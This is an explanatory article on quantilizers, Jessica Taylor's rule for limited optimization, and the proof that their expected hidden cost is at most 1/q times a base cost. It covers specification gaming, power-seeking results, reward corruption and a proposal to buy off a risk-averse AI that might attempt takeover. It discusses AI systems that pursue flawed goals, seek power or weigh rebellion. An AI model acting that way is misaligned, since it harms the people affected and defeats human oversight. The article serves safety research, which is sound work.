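# Quantilizers and the bound on their expected cost

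## The problem quantilizers were proposed to solve

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. An agent that follows the rule starts with options from a source people have some reason to trust, such as the things a human in the same position might do. It scores the options by how well each one serves its goal, as ordinary decision theory recommends, then picks one at random from those near the top, say the best 1%, instead of simply taking the one with the best score.

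The rule is meant to limit damage. The goals people write for machines tend to leave things out, and Taylor proved a bound on the average harm a quantilizer does through these omissions. The idea has mostly not been put into practice, and the *Quantilization* page on the forum LessWrong describes it as more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

### Maximizing a goal that leaves something out

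Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An action with an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so it beats a guaranteed 4. As the philosopher Lara Buchak states the theory, rational agents prefer the act with the highest expected utility, given their own utilities and degrees of belief. AI researchers often model an ideal agent as a maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

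The theory doesn't cover whether the utility function is the right one. Taylor's example, in the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* announcement, is a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market. Its utility function counts money but has no term for whether the market keeps working. Suppose that one trading plan earns slightly more than any other and also crashes the market. The agent's builders would call that plan a catastrophe, but the agent would choose it, because a maximizer picks the highest-ranked plan however small its lead.

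The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a reason to expect disastrous plans to be more common at the top of the ranking than elsewhere, in a passage that Taylor et al. (2016) quote in a survey of open problems in AI alignment. When the objective depends on only some of the variables, Russell wrote, the optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If a little more panic selling brings in one more dollar, and no term in the objective counts against panic selling, then the best plan keeps adding more of it for as long as doing so raises profit. A human trader would give up a little profit to avoid a lot of instability, but the agent's objective has no term that would make this trade worthwhile.

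The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a scenario close to Taylor's, in which autonomous trading models learn that market stress gives them more chances to profit, and so act to make stress more likely. This is arguably worse than Taylor's example, where the crash is an accident. The scenario is hypothetical, and as of April 2025 the Bank saw no sign that such models were in widespread use.

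Adding a penalty for market crashes to the utility function would address only that one harm. Taylor et al. illustrate the general problem with an AI system that builds a house for a homeless family. Its programmers can add a penalty for tearing down the neighbours' houses to get materials, but they cannot foresee every harm of this kind. Giving the system a more limited goal doesn't help much either. A system instructed to make only 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it can reach to check that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors have no faults, because each extra check makes success slightly more probable.

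### Hidden cost

Taylor assumes that the utility function will be incomplete and treats the missing part as an unknown quantity.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the trading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | a | One complete option the agent can choose, which may be a single move or a whole plan | A plan for a day's trades |
| Policy | P | A probability distribution over actions, from which the agent draws one | Any way of picking a plan, random or not |
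| Base distribution | γ | A distribution over actions whose expected cost people believe to be acceptable | How likely a human trader is to adopt each plan |
| Estimated utility | U(a) | The expected utility the agent computes for an action, which may leave out things people care about | Expected profit |
| Hidden cost | c(a) | A non-negative harm of an action that U leaves out and the agent does not know | Damage to the market |
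| Base cost | k | The expected hidden cost of an action drawn from γ, or an upper limit on it | The damage human traders do on average |

The expected hidden cost of an action drawn from γ is k = Σ γ(a) c(a), summed over all actions a. For any other policy P, it is Σ P(a) c(a).

Nobody has to write down the cost function c. People only need to believe that the average cost k is small enough to accept, and they often have decent grounds for believing this. For example, human traders have been at work for a long time and markets mostly survive them, although no one has a complete list of the ways to wreck a market. The approach therefore requires a trustworthy source of actions instead of the usual complete utility function, though such a source may still be a lot to ask for.

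Suppose a human trader is equally likely to adopt any of 10,000 plans. One of them crashes the market, at a hidden cost of 1,000,000, and the rest are harmless, so k is 100. An imitator, an agent that draws from γ unchanged, crashes the market once in 10,000 draws and has the same expected hidden cost as the human, 100. If the crashing plan also has the highest expected profit, a maximizer picks it every time, and its expected hidden cost is 1,000,000. The good record of human traders offers no protection, because a maximizer ignores γ. The imitator is as safe as the human, but it is no more profitable and wastes the machine's ability to rank the plans.

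### Good enough, but which one?

Economics already had a well-known alternative to maximizing. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon doubted that people can do the computations that expected utility theory requires. He suggested that they often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and look for an action that leads to a satisfactory one. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. By that standard $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, although a rational seller would presumably prefer $25,000. Simon's first answer to this objection was that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

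Simon called this kind of choice satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", and meant it to save effort, not to avoid hidden harms. In two chess positions that Simon worked through, the next sixteen moves allowed something like 10^24 legal variations, and searching for a clearly winning line rather than the best one cut the number to examine below 100. In the Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) still recommended satisficing because it gives good enough decisions with a reasonable amount of computation, and because a model that gives up on the optimum can keep more of the detail of the real world.

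The philosopher Nick Bostrom later suggested satisficing as a safety measure for AI, and acknowledged a flaw in it, which Taylor et al. illustrate. In their example, a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips and can accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible. That plan may well have more than a 99.9% chance of success, so the system would accept it and stop searching.

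A threshold only divides actions into acceptable and unacceptable, so it rules out plans that do too little but lets through every plan that does far too much. Simon had noted that the procedure does not guarantee a unique satisfactory action, or even that one exists. The lack of a unique answer hardly matters for the house seller, because the order in which buyers turn up determines which offer is accepted, and any of their offers would be an ordinary sale. A machine's choice depends on the order of its search. Taylor et al. say that satisficing would work fine if the system came across easy strategies before extreme ones, but the threshold does not affect the search order.

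A satisficer might also build a maximizer and hand the job over to it. A maximizer will meet the threshold if anything can, so delegating to one is itself a satisfactory action. This worry is older than quantilizers. LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists a post by Stuart Armstrong from October 2011, "Satisficers want to become maximisers", and another from March 2015, "Satisficers' undefined behaviour".

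### Taylor's proposal

Quantilizing is a version of satisficing that specifies how the agent chooses among acceptable actions. It sets the threshold as a fraction q of the base distribution γ. A 0.01-quantilizer, for example, takes the top 1% of γ, ranked by estimated utility, and draws an action from it at random, in proportion to γ. The plan to make as many paper clips as physically possible may still be in the top 1%, but a human would almost never adopt it, so γ gives it very little probability and the quantilizer will rarely choose it.

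*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it. Selecting as hard as possible for some feature could lead to picking the rotten one. The method is unusual because it lets people trust a class of actions without trusting any single action in it.

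MIRI's announcement gives a medical example. An AI system built to cure cancer might find that it can lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. If that plan is bizarre, meaning improbable under γ, a quantilizer is less likely to adopt it, however high it scores. The announcement gives the same answer to the delegation worry. Building a maximizer may be an excellent way to satisfice, but it is not necessarily a good way to quantilize, and a quantilizer "will avoid" such delegation if it is bizarre under γ. "Will avoid" is slightly too strong, because the agent chooses at random. An action with a small but nonzero probability under γ can still be drawn, and the selection may have multiplied its probability.

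Taylor proved two results about the rule. First, for any non-negative hidden cost, the expected hidden cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the base cost k. Second, no other policy that guarantees this bound for every such cost has a higher expected estimated utility.

In the example with 10,000 plans, a 0.01-quantilizer draws from the 100 most profitable. It crashes the market one time in 100, for an expected hidden cost of 10,000. This is 100 times the human trader's expected hidden cost and one hundredth of the maximizer's. Whether the quantilizer is good enough depends entirely on whether people can tolerate an expected hidden cost of 100 times k.

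Taylor's first post on quantilizers is dated 28 September 2015 on LessWrong. Its title, "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint", is close to a statement of the optimality result. MIRI announced the full paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, in November. On 3 December MIRI (2015) reported that it had been accepted at a workshop on AI, Ethics and Society at AAAI-16, the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. A second post, on 9 January 2016, connected the rule to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. The workshop met in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016, and its papers came out as an AAAI technical report, according to the *AAAI Workshop* (2016) entry in the bibliography dblp. Later work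 dates the paper to either 2015 or 2016. Taylor et al., who use 2015, discuss it under "mild optimization", their name for the problem of designing AI systems that do a task well without trying harder than the task requires.

### Changing the utility function instead

A more recent proposal also tries to make an AI with the wrong goals less dangerous, but it still has the AI maximize expected utility. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends that companies train AIs to have diminishing returns from resources, so that each extra dollar is worth less to the AI than the one before. One of its example utility functions is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. An AI with this utility function would choose $40 for sure, which has a utility of about 0.33, over a 50% chance of $100, which has an expected utility of about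 0.32.

The aim is to make an AI expect less from rebelling than from cooperating. Consider an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If each extra unit of resources is worth the same to it however many it already has, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it cooperative. With the curved utility function above, Forethought calculates that an offer of about $394 is enough, even if the AI thinks it has only a 51% chance of being paid. The proposal includes the caveat that the method stops working for an AI that is nearly certain its rebellion would succeed.

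Diminishing returns change how an agent treats gambles, but they do not restore a variable missing from its utility function. A stock-trading agent with the curve above would still choose a plan that crashes the market if the plan's profit were reliable and the largest available, because the agent would see no gamble to avoid. A quantilizer would rarely choose that plan, however certain the profit, provided that human traders hardly ever adopt it. However, the risk-averse AI needs no base distribution, and people can buy its cooperation for a small sum.

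In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, one of the proposal's authors called quantilizers similar in spirit to the proposal, but said one important difference is that diminishing marginal utility is compatible with expected utility maximization. A quantilizer does not maximize expected utility, at least with respect to U, because it usually takes an action other than the one it ranks highest. The author added that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

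## How a quantilizer chooses an action

Suppose an agent can choose from five actions, A through E. A human in the same position would take A 40% of the time and E 1% of the time, and the agent estimates that E is by far the best.

| Action | Base probability γ(a) | Estimated utility U(a) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 |
| C | 0.20 | 4 |
| D | 0.09 | 6 |
| E | 0.01 | 100 |

An imitator's expected estimated utility is 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.09 × 6 + 0.01 × 100 = 3.34. A maximizer always takes E, which has an estimated utility of 100. E might be a good idea that people seldom think of, or it might have a large hidden cost, and the table doesn't show which.

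A q-quantilizer chooses in four steps:

1. Rank the actions by estimated utility, highest first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q. If an action would take the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Divide each of the counted probabilities by q, so that they sum to 1.
4. Draw one action from the resulting distribution.

At q = 0.1, the 0.1 of probability consists of 0.01 from E and 0.09 from D. Dividing each by 0.1 gives D a probability of 0.9 and E a probability of 0.1. The expected value of this policy is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 100 = 15.4, more than four times the imitator's.

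At q = 0.2, E and D account for 0.1 of the base probability, which leaves 0.1 for C. C has a base probability of 0.2, so only half of it is included. The policy chooses C with probability 0.5, D with probability 0.45 and E with probability 0.05, and it earns 9.7 on average.

D is nine times as likely as E in both policies, as it is for the human. Once an action is in the top fraction, a higher score doesn't make it more likely relative to the other actions in that fraction.

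A quantilizer draws at random because always taking one action, such as the one at the 95th percentile, can make that action much more likely than it was under the base distribution. In the table, the action at the 95th percentile is D, and always taking it would raise its probability from 0.09 to 1, a factor of about 11. In the trading example, always taking one of the 10,000 plans makes it 10,000 times as likely, wherever it ranks, so the agent is no safer than a maximizer if that plan is the harmful one. A 0.01-quantilizer makes each plan it might choose only 100 times as likely.

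### The definition in three cases

For any action a, let G(a) be the total base probability of the actions with a strictly higher estimated utility. Let T(a) be the total base probability of the actions with exactly the same estimated utility as a, including a itself. The q-quantilizer then gives a the following probability:

| Position of a | Condition | P(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | G(a) + T(a) ≤ q | γ(a) / q |
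| At the threshold | G(a) < q < G(a) + T(a) | (γ(a) / T(a)) × (q − G(a)) / q |
| Below the threshold | G(a) ≥ q | 0 |

C is at the threshold when q = 0.2. The actions above it have a total base probability of 0.10 and no other action ties with it, so P(C) = 1 × (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 0.5.

The middle case is needed because the simpler alternatives produce the wrong policy. If C got its full share, 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, the probabilities would sum to 1.5. Scaling them back down to 1 produces the policy of a 0.3-quantilizer, which is more cautious than the one requested. Leaving C out and scaling up D and E produces the policy of a 0.1-quantilizer, which makes E ten times as likely as it is for the human, when q = 0.2 should allow a factor of at most five. Counting part of C avoids both errors and lets the policy change smoothly as q changes.

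### Ties

Published definitions differ on how to handle actions that tie at the threshold. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) follows Taylor's paper and puts tied actions in an arbitrary order. One of them is then the threshold action, and it gets the probability left over from the actions ranked above it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) instead divides the leftover probability among all the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities, which requires no arbitrary order. Taylor's original 2015 definition and the table of cases above do the same.

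Suppose D had a utility of 4, the same as C. At q = 0.2, E accounts for 0.01 of the probability mass, and C and D together account for the remaining 0.19.

| Rule for the tie | P(C) | P(D) | P(E) | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ranked first | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 8.8 |
| D ranked first | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 8.8 |
| Shared in proportion to γ | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 8.8 |

All three policies have the same expected estimated utility, because the tied actions have equal estimated utility. None of them makes any action more than 1/q = 5 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. They can still differ in hidden cost, since C and D may do different amounts of harm.

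Ties matter more when the utility function is coarse. Suppose people steer a robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed half the time, and U is 1 for coffee and 0 for no coffee. All the successful ways of moving the robot tie for the highest utility, and their total base probability is 0.5. A 0.25-quantilizer that shares probability among tied actions in proportion to γ draws from all of them, making each twice as likely as it was under the human operators. If the quantilizer instead ranks tied actions in an arbitrary order, it makes some of the successful movements four times as likely and never uses the rest. It makes coffee every time in either case, so the arbitrary order concentrates the agent's behaviour without improving the result. The choice also depends on the order in which the agent considers its options, as it does in satisficing.

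### From imitation to the best available action

| q | A | B | C | D | E | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 5.48 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 15.4 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 24.8 |
| 0.01 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the whole base distribution with its probabilities unchanged, so a 1-quantilizer is an imitator. As q falls, the policy drops the lowest-ranked actions and shifts probability toward the top. How low to set q depends on how much hidden cost people can tolerate.

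In this example, the policy stops changing once q falls to 0.01, the base probability of E. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer keeps only a tenth of E's base probability, and dividing that 0.001 by q still gives E a probability of 1. With any finite number of actions, lowering q has no further effect once it is no larger than the base probability of the best action, or the total base probability of all the actions tied for best.

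When the actions form a continuum, lowering q keeps narrowing the range the quantilizer draws from. Suppose the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, its utility is the number itself, and the base distribution is uniform. A 0.125-quantilizer draws uniformly from the numbers between 0.875 and 1, and a 0.01-quantilizer from those between 0.99 and 1. The threshold also needs no special treatment here, because no single number has a positive probability.

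The formula divides by q, so it has no value at q = 0. Carey describes the limit as q approaches 0 as the best action in the support of the base distribution, meaning the best among the actions with a base probability above zero. This is not quite a maximizer, though people sometimes call a quantilizer with q = 0 one. If the example had a sixth action, F, with an estimated utility of 1,000 and a base probability of 0, a maximizer would take it. A quantilizer would not take F at any q, because F adds nothing to the total in step 2 and gets 0 / q = 0 in step 3.

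### Only the ranking counts

The size of the gap between E's estimated utility of 100 and D's 6 has no effect on what the quantilizer does. If E's estimated utility were 7 or a million, the ranking would be the same, and so would the policy at every q, though the estimated earnings would change. With E at 7, the 0.1-quantilizer would still take E a tenth of the time, but its estimated earnings would average 6.1 instead of 15.4.

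Some other randomized rules respond to the gap. Turner and Tadepalli also analyse Boltzmann rationality, a common model of noisy choice, which in its simplest form gives each action a probability proportional to e^U. In the example, that rule would choose E about 70% of the time if E's utility were 7, and almost always if it were 100. An error that inflated E's utility would therefore make E more likely. An error affects a quantilizer's choice only if it changes the order of the actions, and no error, however large, can make an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ.

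A quantilizer ranks actions by their *expected* utilities, so the utilities of individual outcomes still matter. Suppose D's expected utility of 6 comes from an even chance of 12 or 0, while the other actions have certain outcomes. Replacing every outcome's utility with its square root leaves the outcomes in the same order, but D now has an expected utility of about 1.7 and C has 2. C moves ahead of D, and the 0.1-quantilizer takes C 90% of the time instead of D. A designer can therefore still build an aversion to gambles into the utility function.

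Because it ignores the gap, a quantilizer also can't treat a suspiciously high score as a warning. Alex Altair asked on LessWrong in May 2023 why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. In the example, an agent could skip the top 1% of γ and draw from the next 10%. It would take D with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1, and would never take E. This helps if E is the harmful action, but it lowers the estimated earnings from 15.4 to 5.8 and doesn't protect against harmful actions slightly lower in the ranking. D is still ten times as likely as it was for the human. Cutting off the top makes sense for someone with a specific reason to think the harm is concentrated there. The basic quantilizer doesn't assume that anyone has such a reason.

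### Many versions of one dangerous action

Popular explanations often say that a quantilizer lists possible actions, ranks them, and picks one at random from the top 10%. A reader of one such explanation on LessWrong asked whether a superintelligent system could fill the top of its list with thousands of trivial variations on one effective, dangerous action.

If the rule counted entries on a list, splitting an action into variants could change how likely the agent is to choose it. Suppose E in the example were replaced with 1,000 variants that differ only in some irrelevant detail, each with a utility of 100. The list would then have 1,004 entries, and its top 10% would consist entirely of variants of E. An agent that picked at random from that top 10% would be certain to do E in some form.

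A quantilizer counts base probability instead, as someone pointed out in reply to this reader. Listing 1,000 ways to do E doesn't make a human who does E 1% of the time do it more often. The variants share the original 0.01, so each has a base probability of 0.00001 if they are equally likely. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer gives each variant a probability of 0.0001. Their total is 0.1, the same as E had before, and D keeps its 0.9.

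The reply depends on where γ comes from. If the designers built the base distribution by giving each listed option the same weight, then adding variants would change γ itself, and the objection would succeed. Turner and Tadepalli prove a related result for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. In one of their examples, Pac-Man can either die at once or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Any three different utilities can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. With a uniform base and q = 1/3, the quantilizer takes the best outcome, which is death in two of the six cases and survival in the other four. More generally, suppose one set of options contains n separate copies of another, meaning that swapping utilities can turn the smaller set into each copy. Then, for any utility function, the quantilizer favours the larger set under at least n times as many rearrangements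 of the utilities as it favours the smaller one.

Turner and Tadepalli treat staying alive as a simple case of seeking power, because it keeps more outcomes within reach. They show that maximizers and satisficers both tend to seek power, so a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution does too. The result does not apply when the base distribution is drawn from human behaviour, because such a distribution can give one ordinary option more probability than a thousand strange ones combined.

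A uniform base distribution can also make the agent useless. Almost all random motor commands would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, and so would most of the best 1% of them. The agent would need an extremely small q to make coffee at all. With the joystick operators' actions as the base distribution, q = 0.5 is enough to make coffee every time.

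## Why expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost

In the five-action example, the 0.1-quantilizer takes D and E ten times as often as the human does, and never takes A, B or C. Since no action becomes more than ten times as likely, the average harm can be at most ten times the human's, whatever harm each action does. Taylor proves this formally.

### The probability cap

The proof starts by showing that a q-quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its base probability. This condition is the probability cap:

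P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q, for every action a.

An action above the threshold has a probability of exactly γ(a)/q, so it meets the cap with nothing to spare. An action below the threshold has a probability of 0. The only case that takes any work is an action at the threshold, whose probability is

P(a) = (γ(a) / q) × (q − G(a)) / T(a).

Here q − G(a) is the probability still needed to reach q, and T(a) is the combined probability of the action and its ties. An action is at the threshold only when T(a) is greater than q − G(a), so the last fraction is less than 1 and P(a) is less than γ(a)/q. In the example with q = 0.2, C's probability of 0.5 is half of this limit.

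Carey puts tied actions in an arbitrary order, so the proof for the threshold action is slightly different. The threshold action and the actions ranked above it have a total base probability of at least q, so their base probabilities divided by q sum to at least 1. The threshold action gets 1 minus the shares of the actions above it, which is therefore at most its own γ(a)/q. The cap holds under either treatment of ties.

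For a continuum of actions, the same argument applies to probability densities. If the base distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, a 0.125-quantilizer has eight times the base density on the top eighth of the range and zero density elsewhere.

### From the cap to the bound

Hidden cost is never negative, so multiplying both sides of the cap by c(a) keeps the inequality pointing the same way:

P(a) c(a) ≤ γ(a) c(a) / q.

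Adding this up over all actions gives the bound:

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a) = k/q.

The bound does not depend on the accuracy of U. The utility estimate U determines which actions are in the top fraction, but the proof works for any ranking. Even if an adversary had rigged U to rank the most harmful actions highest, the expected cost would still be at most k/q.

Suppose an agent chose its top fraction at random instead of using U. Given 10,000 equally likely trading plans, it would pick 100 at random and then draw one of those. Each plan would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen, as it does for the human trader, so the expected hidden cost would be exactly k. Selecting with U instead can multiply that cost by at most 1/q. The benefit depends on U being reasonably good. If U is worthless, a 0.01-quantilizer may do up to 100 times the harm and earn nothing extra.

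### Where the harm lies

The table shows five ways to place hidden costs on the actions in the example. Each gives the human an expected hidden cost of 1. (The 11.1 is 100/9, rounded.)

| Hidden cost | Human (k) | 0.2-quantilizer | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on E | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 11.1 on D | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 on C | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
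| 1 on every action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At q = 0.1 the bound is 10, and the first two rows reach it. The bound is therefore tight, meaning that no number smaller than k/q would be correct for every possible hidden cost. The highest-ranked action doesn't have to be the harmful one for this to happen, since D adds as much to the expected cost as E does when its cost makes up the same share of k.

Subtracting the expected cost from the limit shows when the two are equal:

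k/q − Σ P(a) c(a) = Σ (γ(a)/q − P(a)) c(a).

No term on the right is negative, and the sum is zero only if all the hidden cost falls on actions that have the full probability γ(a)/q. At q = 0.2, C has half of its full probability, so a cost on C alone produces an expected cost of 2.5 times the base cost rather than 5 times.

The other rows show how far below the limit the actual cost can be. If the harm comes from A, the quantilizer does less damage than the human, because it never takes A. This could easily happen if, for example, most of the hidden cost of human driving came from clumsy manoeuvres that also score badly on U. If every action has the same cost, the expected cost is the same under any policy.

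The maximizer does no hidden harm in three of the five rows, and in the second it beats both quantilizers. But nobody knows in advance which row describes the world. Given only that k = 1, the maximizer's expected hidden cost could be as high as 100, compared with 10 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs hidden cost to be non-negative. Suppose that A has a hidden cost of −250 (a benefit) and E has a hidden cost of 10,100. The human's average hidden cost is 0.01 × 10,100 − 0.40 × 250 = 1, which looks harmless. The 0.1-quantilizer takes E a tenth of the time, ten times as often as the human, and never takes A, whose benefit offset most of E's cost in the human's average. Its expected hidden cost is therefore 1,010.

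If no action has a hidden benefit larger than some number b, a weaker bound still holds. Adding b to every action's cost makes all the costs non-negative and raises the base cost to k + b. Applying the original bound and then subtracting b gives an expected hidden cost of at most k/q + b(1 − q)/q. Carey proves an equivalent result. At q = 0.1 the bound is 10k + 9b, or 2,260 in this example. Carey also shows that if hidden benefits and harms have no limit, any policy other than exact imitation can do unlimited damage, even when the human's average looks fine.

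A designer can avoid the problem by counting only harms. For instance, c(a) could be the amount by which an action turns out worse than doing nothing, or zero if it turns out better. This raises the base cost in the example from 1 to 101, because A's benefit no longer cancels any of E's harm. The limit is then 1,010, which is exactly the quantilizer's expected cost. The drawback is that people have to find the larger k acceptable.

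The base cost k must also be finite, because otherwise the bound is infinite and excludes nothing. If human extinction has infinite cost, k is infinite whenever an action with positive base probability has any chance of causing it. k can also be infinite when every action has a finite cost. For example, suppose there are infinitely many actions, and action n has a base probability of 1/2ⁿ and a cost of 2ⁿ. Each action then adds 1 to k, so k is infinite.

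The proof also assumes that an action costs the same whoever takes it, since it uses one c(a) for both the human and the machine. Suppose a human trader's largest orders do little damage because a colleague usually phones to check them, while the machine's orders go straight to the exchange. Costs estimated from the human's record would then be too low for the machine's orders. If the machine's version of an action can cost up to three times as much, the limit rises to 3k/q. Defining actions more fully helps, for example by treating "place the order and wait for the call" as a different action from "place the order".

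The proof covers one draw from one distribution. An action can be a plan for a whole year, in which case the bound applies to the whole year. But if an agent draws a new action every minute, the bound applies to each draw separately and may not cover harm that builds up through a combination of actions.

### Events instead of costs

Many people find it easier to judge how often something happens than to put a number on its harm. The bound has a version for them. Let c(a) be the probability that some event follows action a. The base cost is then the event's probability under the base distribution, which can be called ε, and the bound becomes:

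An event with base probability ε happens under a q-quantilizer with probability at most ε/q.

At q = 0.01, an event with a base probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in ten thousand under the quantilizer. The limit of ε/q, where ε is the event's base probability, applies to all events at once, including ones nobody has described or thought of beforehand. It is no use when ε is q or more, since ε/q is then at least 1.

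The cap also applies to omissions, since failing to do something is an event. It limits only how much an event's probability can rise, so a quantilizer may largely stop doing something that people do almost every time. If human operators skip a safety check once in 1,000 tasks, a 0.01-quantilizer may skip it in up to one task in ten.

Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues use similar reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for an agent that can't trust its reward signal. The agent must settle in one state of its environment. True rewards run from 0 to 1, and a few corrupt states display a false reward. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose displayed reward passes a threshold. Suppose 0.1% of the states are corrupt and the threshold is 0.968. If high rewards are common enough that at least 3.2% of the states pass, the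 chance of settling in a corrupt one is at most 0.1/3.2, or about 3.1%. If the chosen state isn't corrupt, its true reward is at least 0.968. The expected true reward is therefore at least 0.969 × 0.968, or about 0.94, so the agent loses at most about 0.06 compared with one that knows which states are corrupt.

The same inequality appears in research on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a generative model with a "safe" model trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. They limit how much more likely the first model is than the safe one to produce any given output, then add up the probabilities of all outputs substantially similar to the work. For example, if no output is more than 1,000 times as likely, copying is at most 1,000 times as likely as it would be by coincidence. They measure the gap by the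 logarithm of the largest ratio of probabilities, known as the maximum KL divergence or the Rényi divergence of order infinity. For a q-quantilizer compared with γ, this is at most log₂(1/q), or about 6.6 bits at q = 0.01.

Their guarantee also covers one output at a time. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy the guarantee and still let a user recover training data word for word through a fixed series of prompts.

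### A limit on an average, relative to the base

The bound is a multiple of the base cost k, so it gives little protection when k is high. Vyas and colleagues give an example of a relative guarantee that holds without preventing copying. A user pastes a copyrighted text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print it too, so the model being compared with it can produce a perfect copy and still easily meet the condition. They consider this reasonable because the model behaves like a tool that never had access to the work. For a quantilizer, the equivalent is a base distribution that already does serious harm. The expected cost is still at most k/q, but k itself is already unacceptably high.

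People also have to know roughly what k is, and even a large sample without a crash can leave k too uncertain. Suppose traders drew 10,000 plans independently from γ and none crashed the market. If the true crash probability were 3 in 10,000, they would still get this result about 5% of the time. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer could then crash the market up to 3% of the time. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need to draw about three million plans without a crash.

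Even with a small k, a single draw can be a disaster. In the trading example, the 0.01-quantilizer has an expected hidden cost of 10,000, but it does no damage 99 times out of 100 and crashes the market the other time, at a cost of 1,000,000. The bound does limit how often large losses occur. If the expected cost is at most k/q, the probability of drawing an action that costs at least t is at most k/(qt), because a higher probability would push the expected cost above k/q. With k = 100, q = 0.01 and t = 1,000,000, this limit is 1%, which is exactly the probability of a crash in the example.

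An experiment by Everitt and colleagues shows the same spread. They put agents on a small grid with two tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Over 100 runs, an agent that quantilized with a threshold of 0.5 averaged a true reward of 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Picking one of the three tiles at random and staying there would give an average of 0.6 and the same standard deviation, so the agent probably did well in about two thirds of the runs and got almost nothing in the rest. An agent using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged 0.03 because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile.

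### Why the agent has to draw at random

A rule that always takes one action a makes that action 1/γ(a) times as likely as it is under the base distribution γ. This factor is 2.5 for action A, but it grows without bound as the action's base probability shrinks.

One possible fix is to penalize actions that people rarely take, by having the agent choose the action with the highest value of U(a) + λ ln γ(a). A larger λ pulls the agent more strongly toward ordinary behaviour. In the five-action example, this rule always takes E when λ is below about 27 and always takes A when λ is higher. It never mixes the two or takes B, C or D.

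Suppose each of the five actions comes in 1,000 equally likely variants, all with the same estimated utility. The penalty grows by the same amount for every variant, so the rule makes the same choice between E and A as before. With λ = 20 it picks one variant of E, which has a base probability of 0.00001, so the rule makes that variant 100,000 times as likely. If only this variant is harmful, at a cost of 100,000, then k is still 1 but the expected hidden cost is 100,000. The 0.1-quantilizer picks that variant once in 10,000 draws, for an expected hidden cost of 10. Raising λ to 30 doesn't remove the problem, because the rule then picks one variant of A and makes it 2,500 times as likely.

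Carey concludes that when actions form a continuum, any rule that picks a single action has no limit on its hidden cost, because each action has a base probability of zero. This includes rules that use a weighted sum of reward and imitation, as did all the published methods for combining the two that Carey knew of in 2019. Those methods weren't designed to protect against errors in the reward, and Carey's result implies that they can fail arbitrarily badly if people use them for that purpose.

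Acting at random can make an agent safer because the harmful plan may be the one a maximizer would choose. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomness wouldn't help if the errors were placed at random. If the crashing plan were equally likely to be any of the 10,000, regardless of its profit, a maximizer would crash the market with probability 1 in 10,000, the same as the human. They compare acting at random with shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, an algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling is a good defence when someone might supply one of those few on purpose.

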